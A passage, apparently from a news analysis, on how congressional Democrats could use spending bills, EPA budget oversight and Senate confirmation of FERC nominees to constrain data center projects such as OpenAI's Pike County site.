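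Congress has to pass spending bills every year, which gives Democrats some leverage over a president who can veto everything else they pass. They could try to bar the Department of Energy from spending money on leasing federal land for data centers, which would threaten part of the Pike County project if the necessary agreements were unfinished. Pingree's subcommittee also writes the Environmental Protection Agency's budget, so she could press for money to monitor pollution from gas plants at data centers.

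Trump could veto a spending bill too, and a long disagreement could shut down parts of the government. Democrats would have to decide whether data centers were worth that risk when they also had health care and other priorities to fight for.

A simple majority of the Senate can also reject Trump's nominees to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale power markets and interstate transmission. Democrats could refuse to confirm anyone who would not commit to protecting households from data center costs. An unfavorable commission could affect OpenAI's projects in many states, even if Congress never passed a law on data centers.
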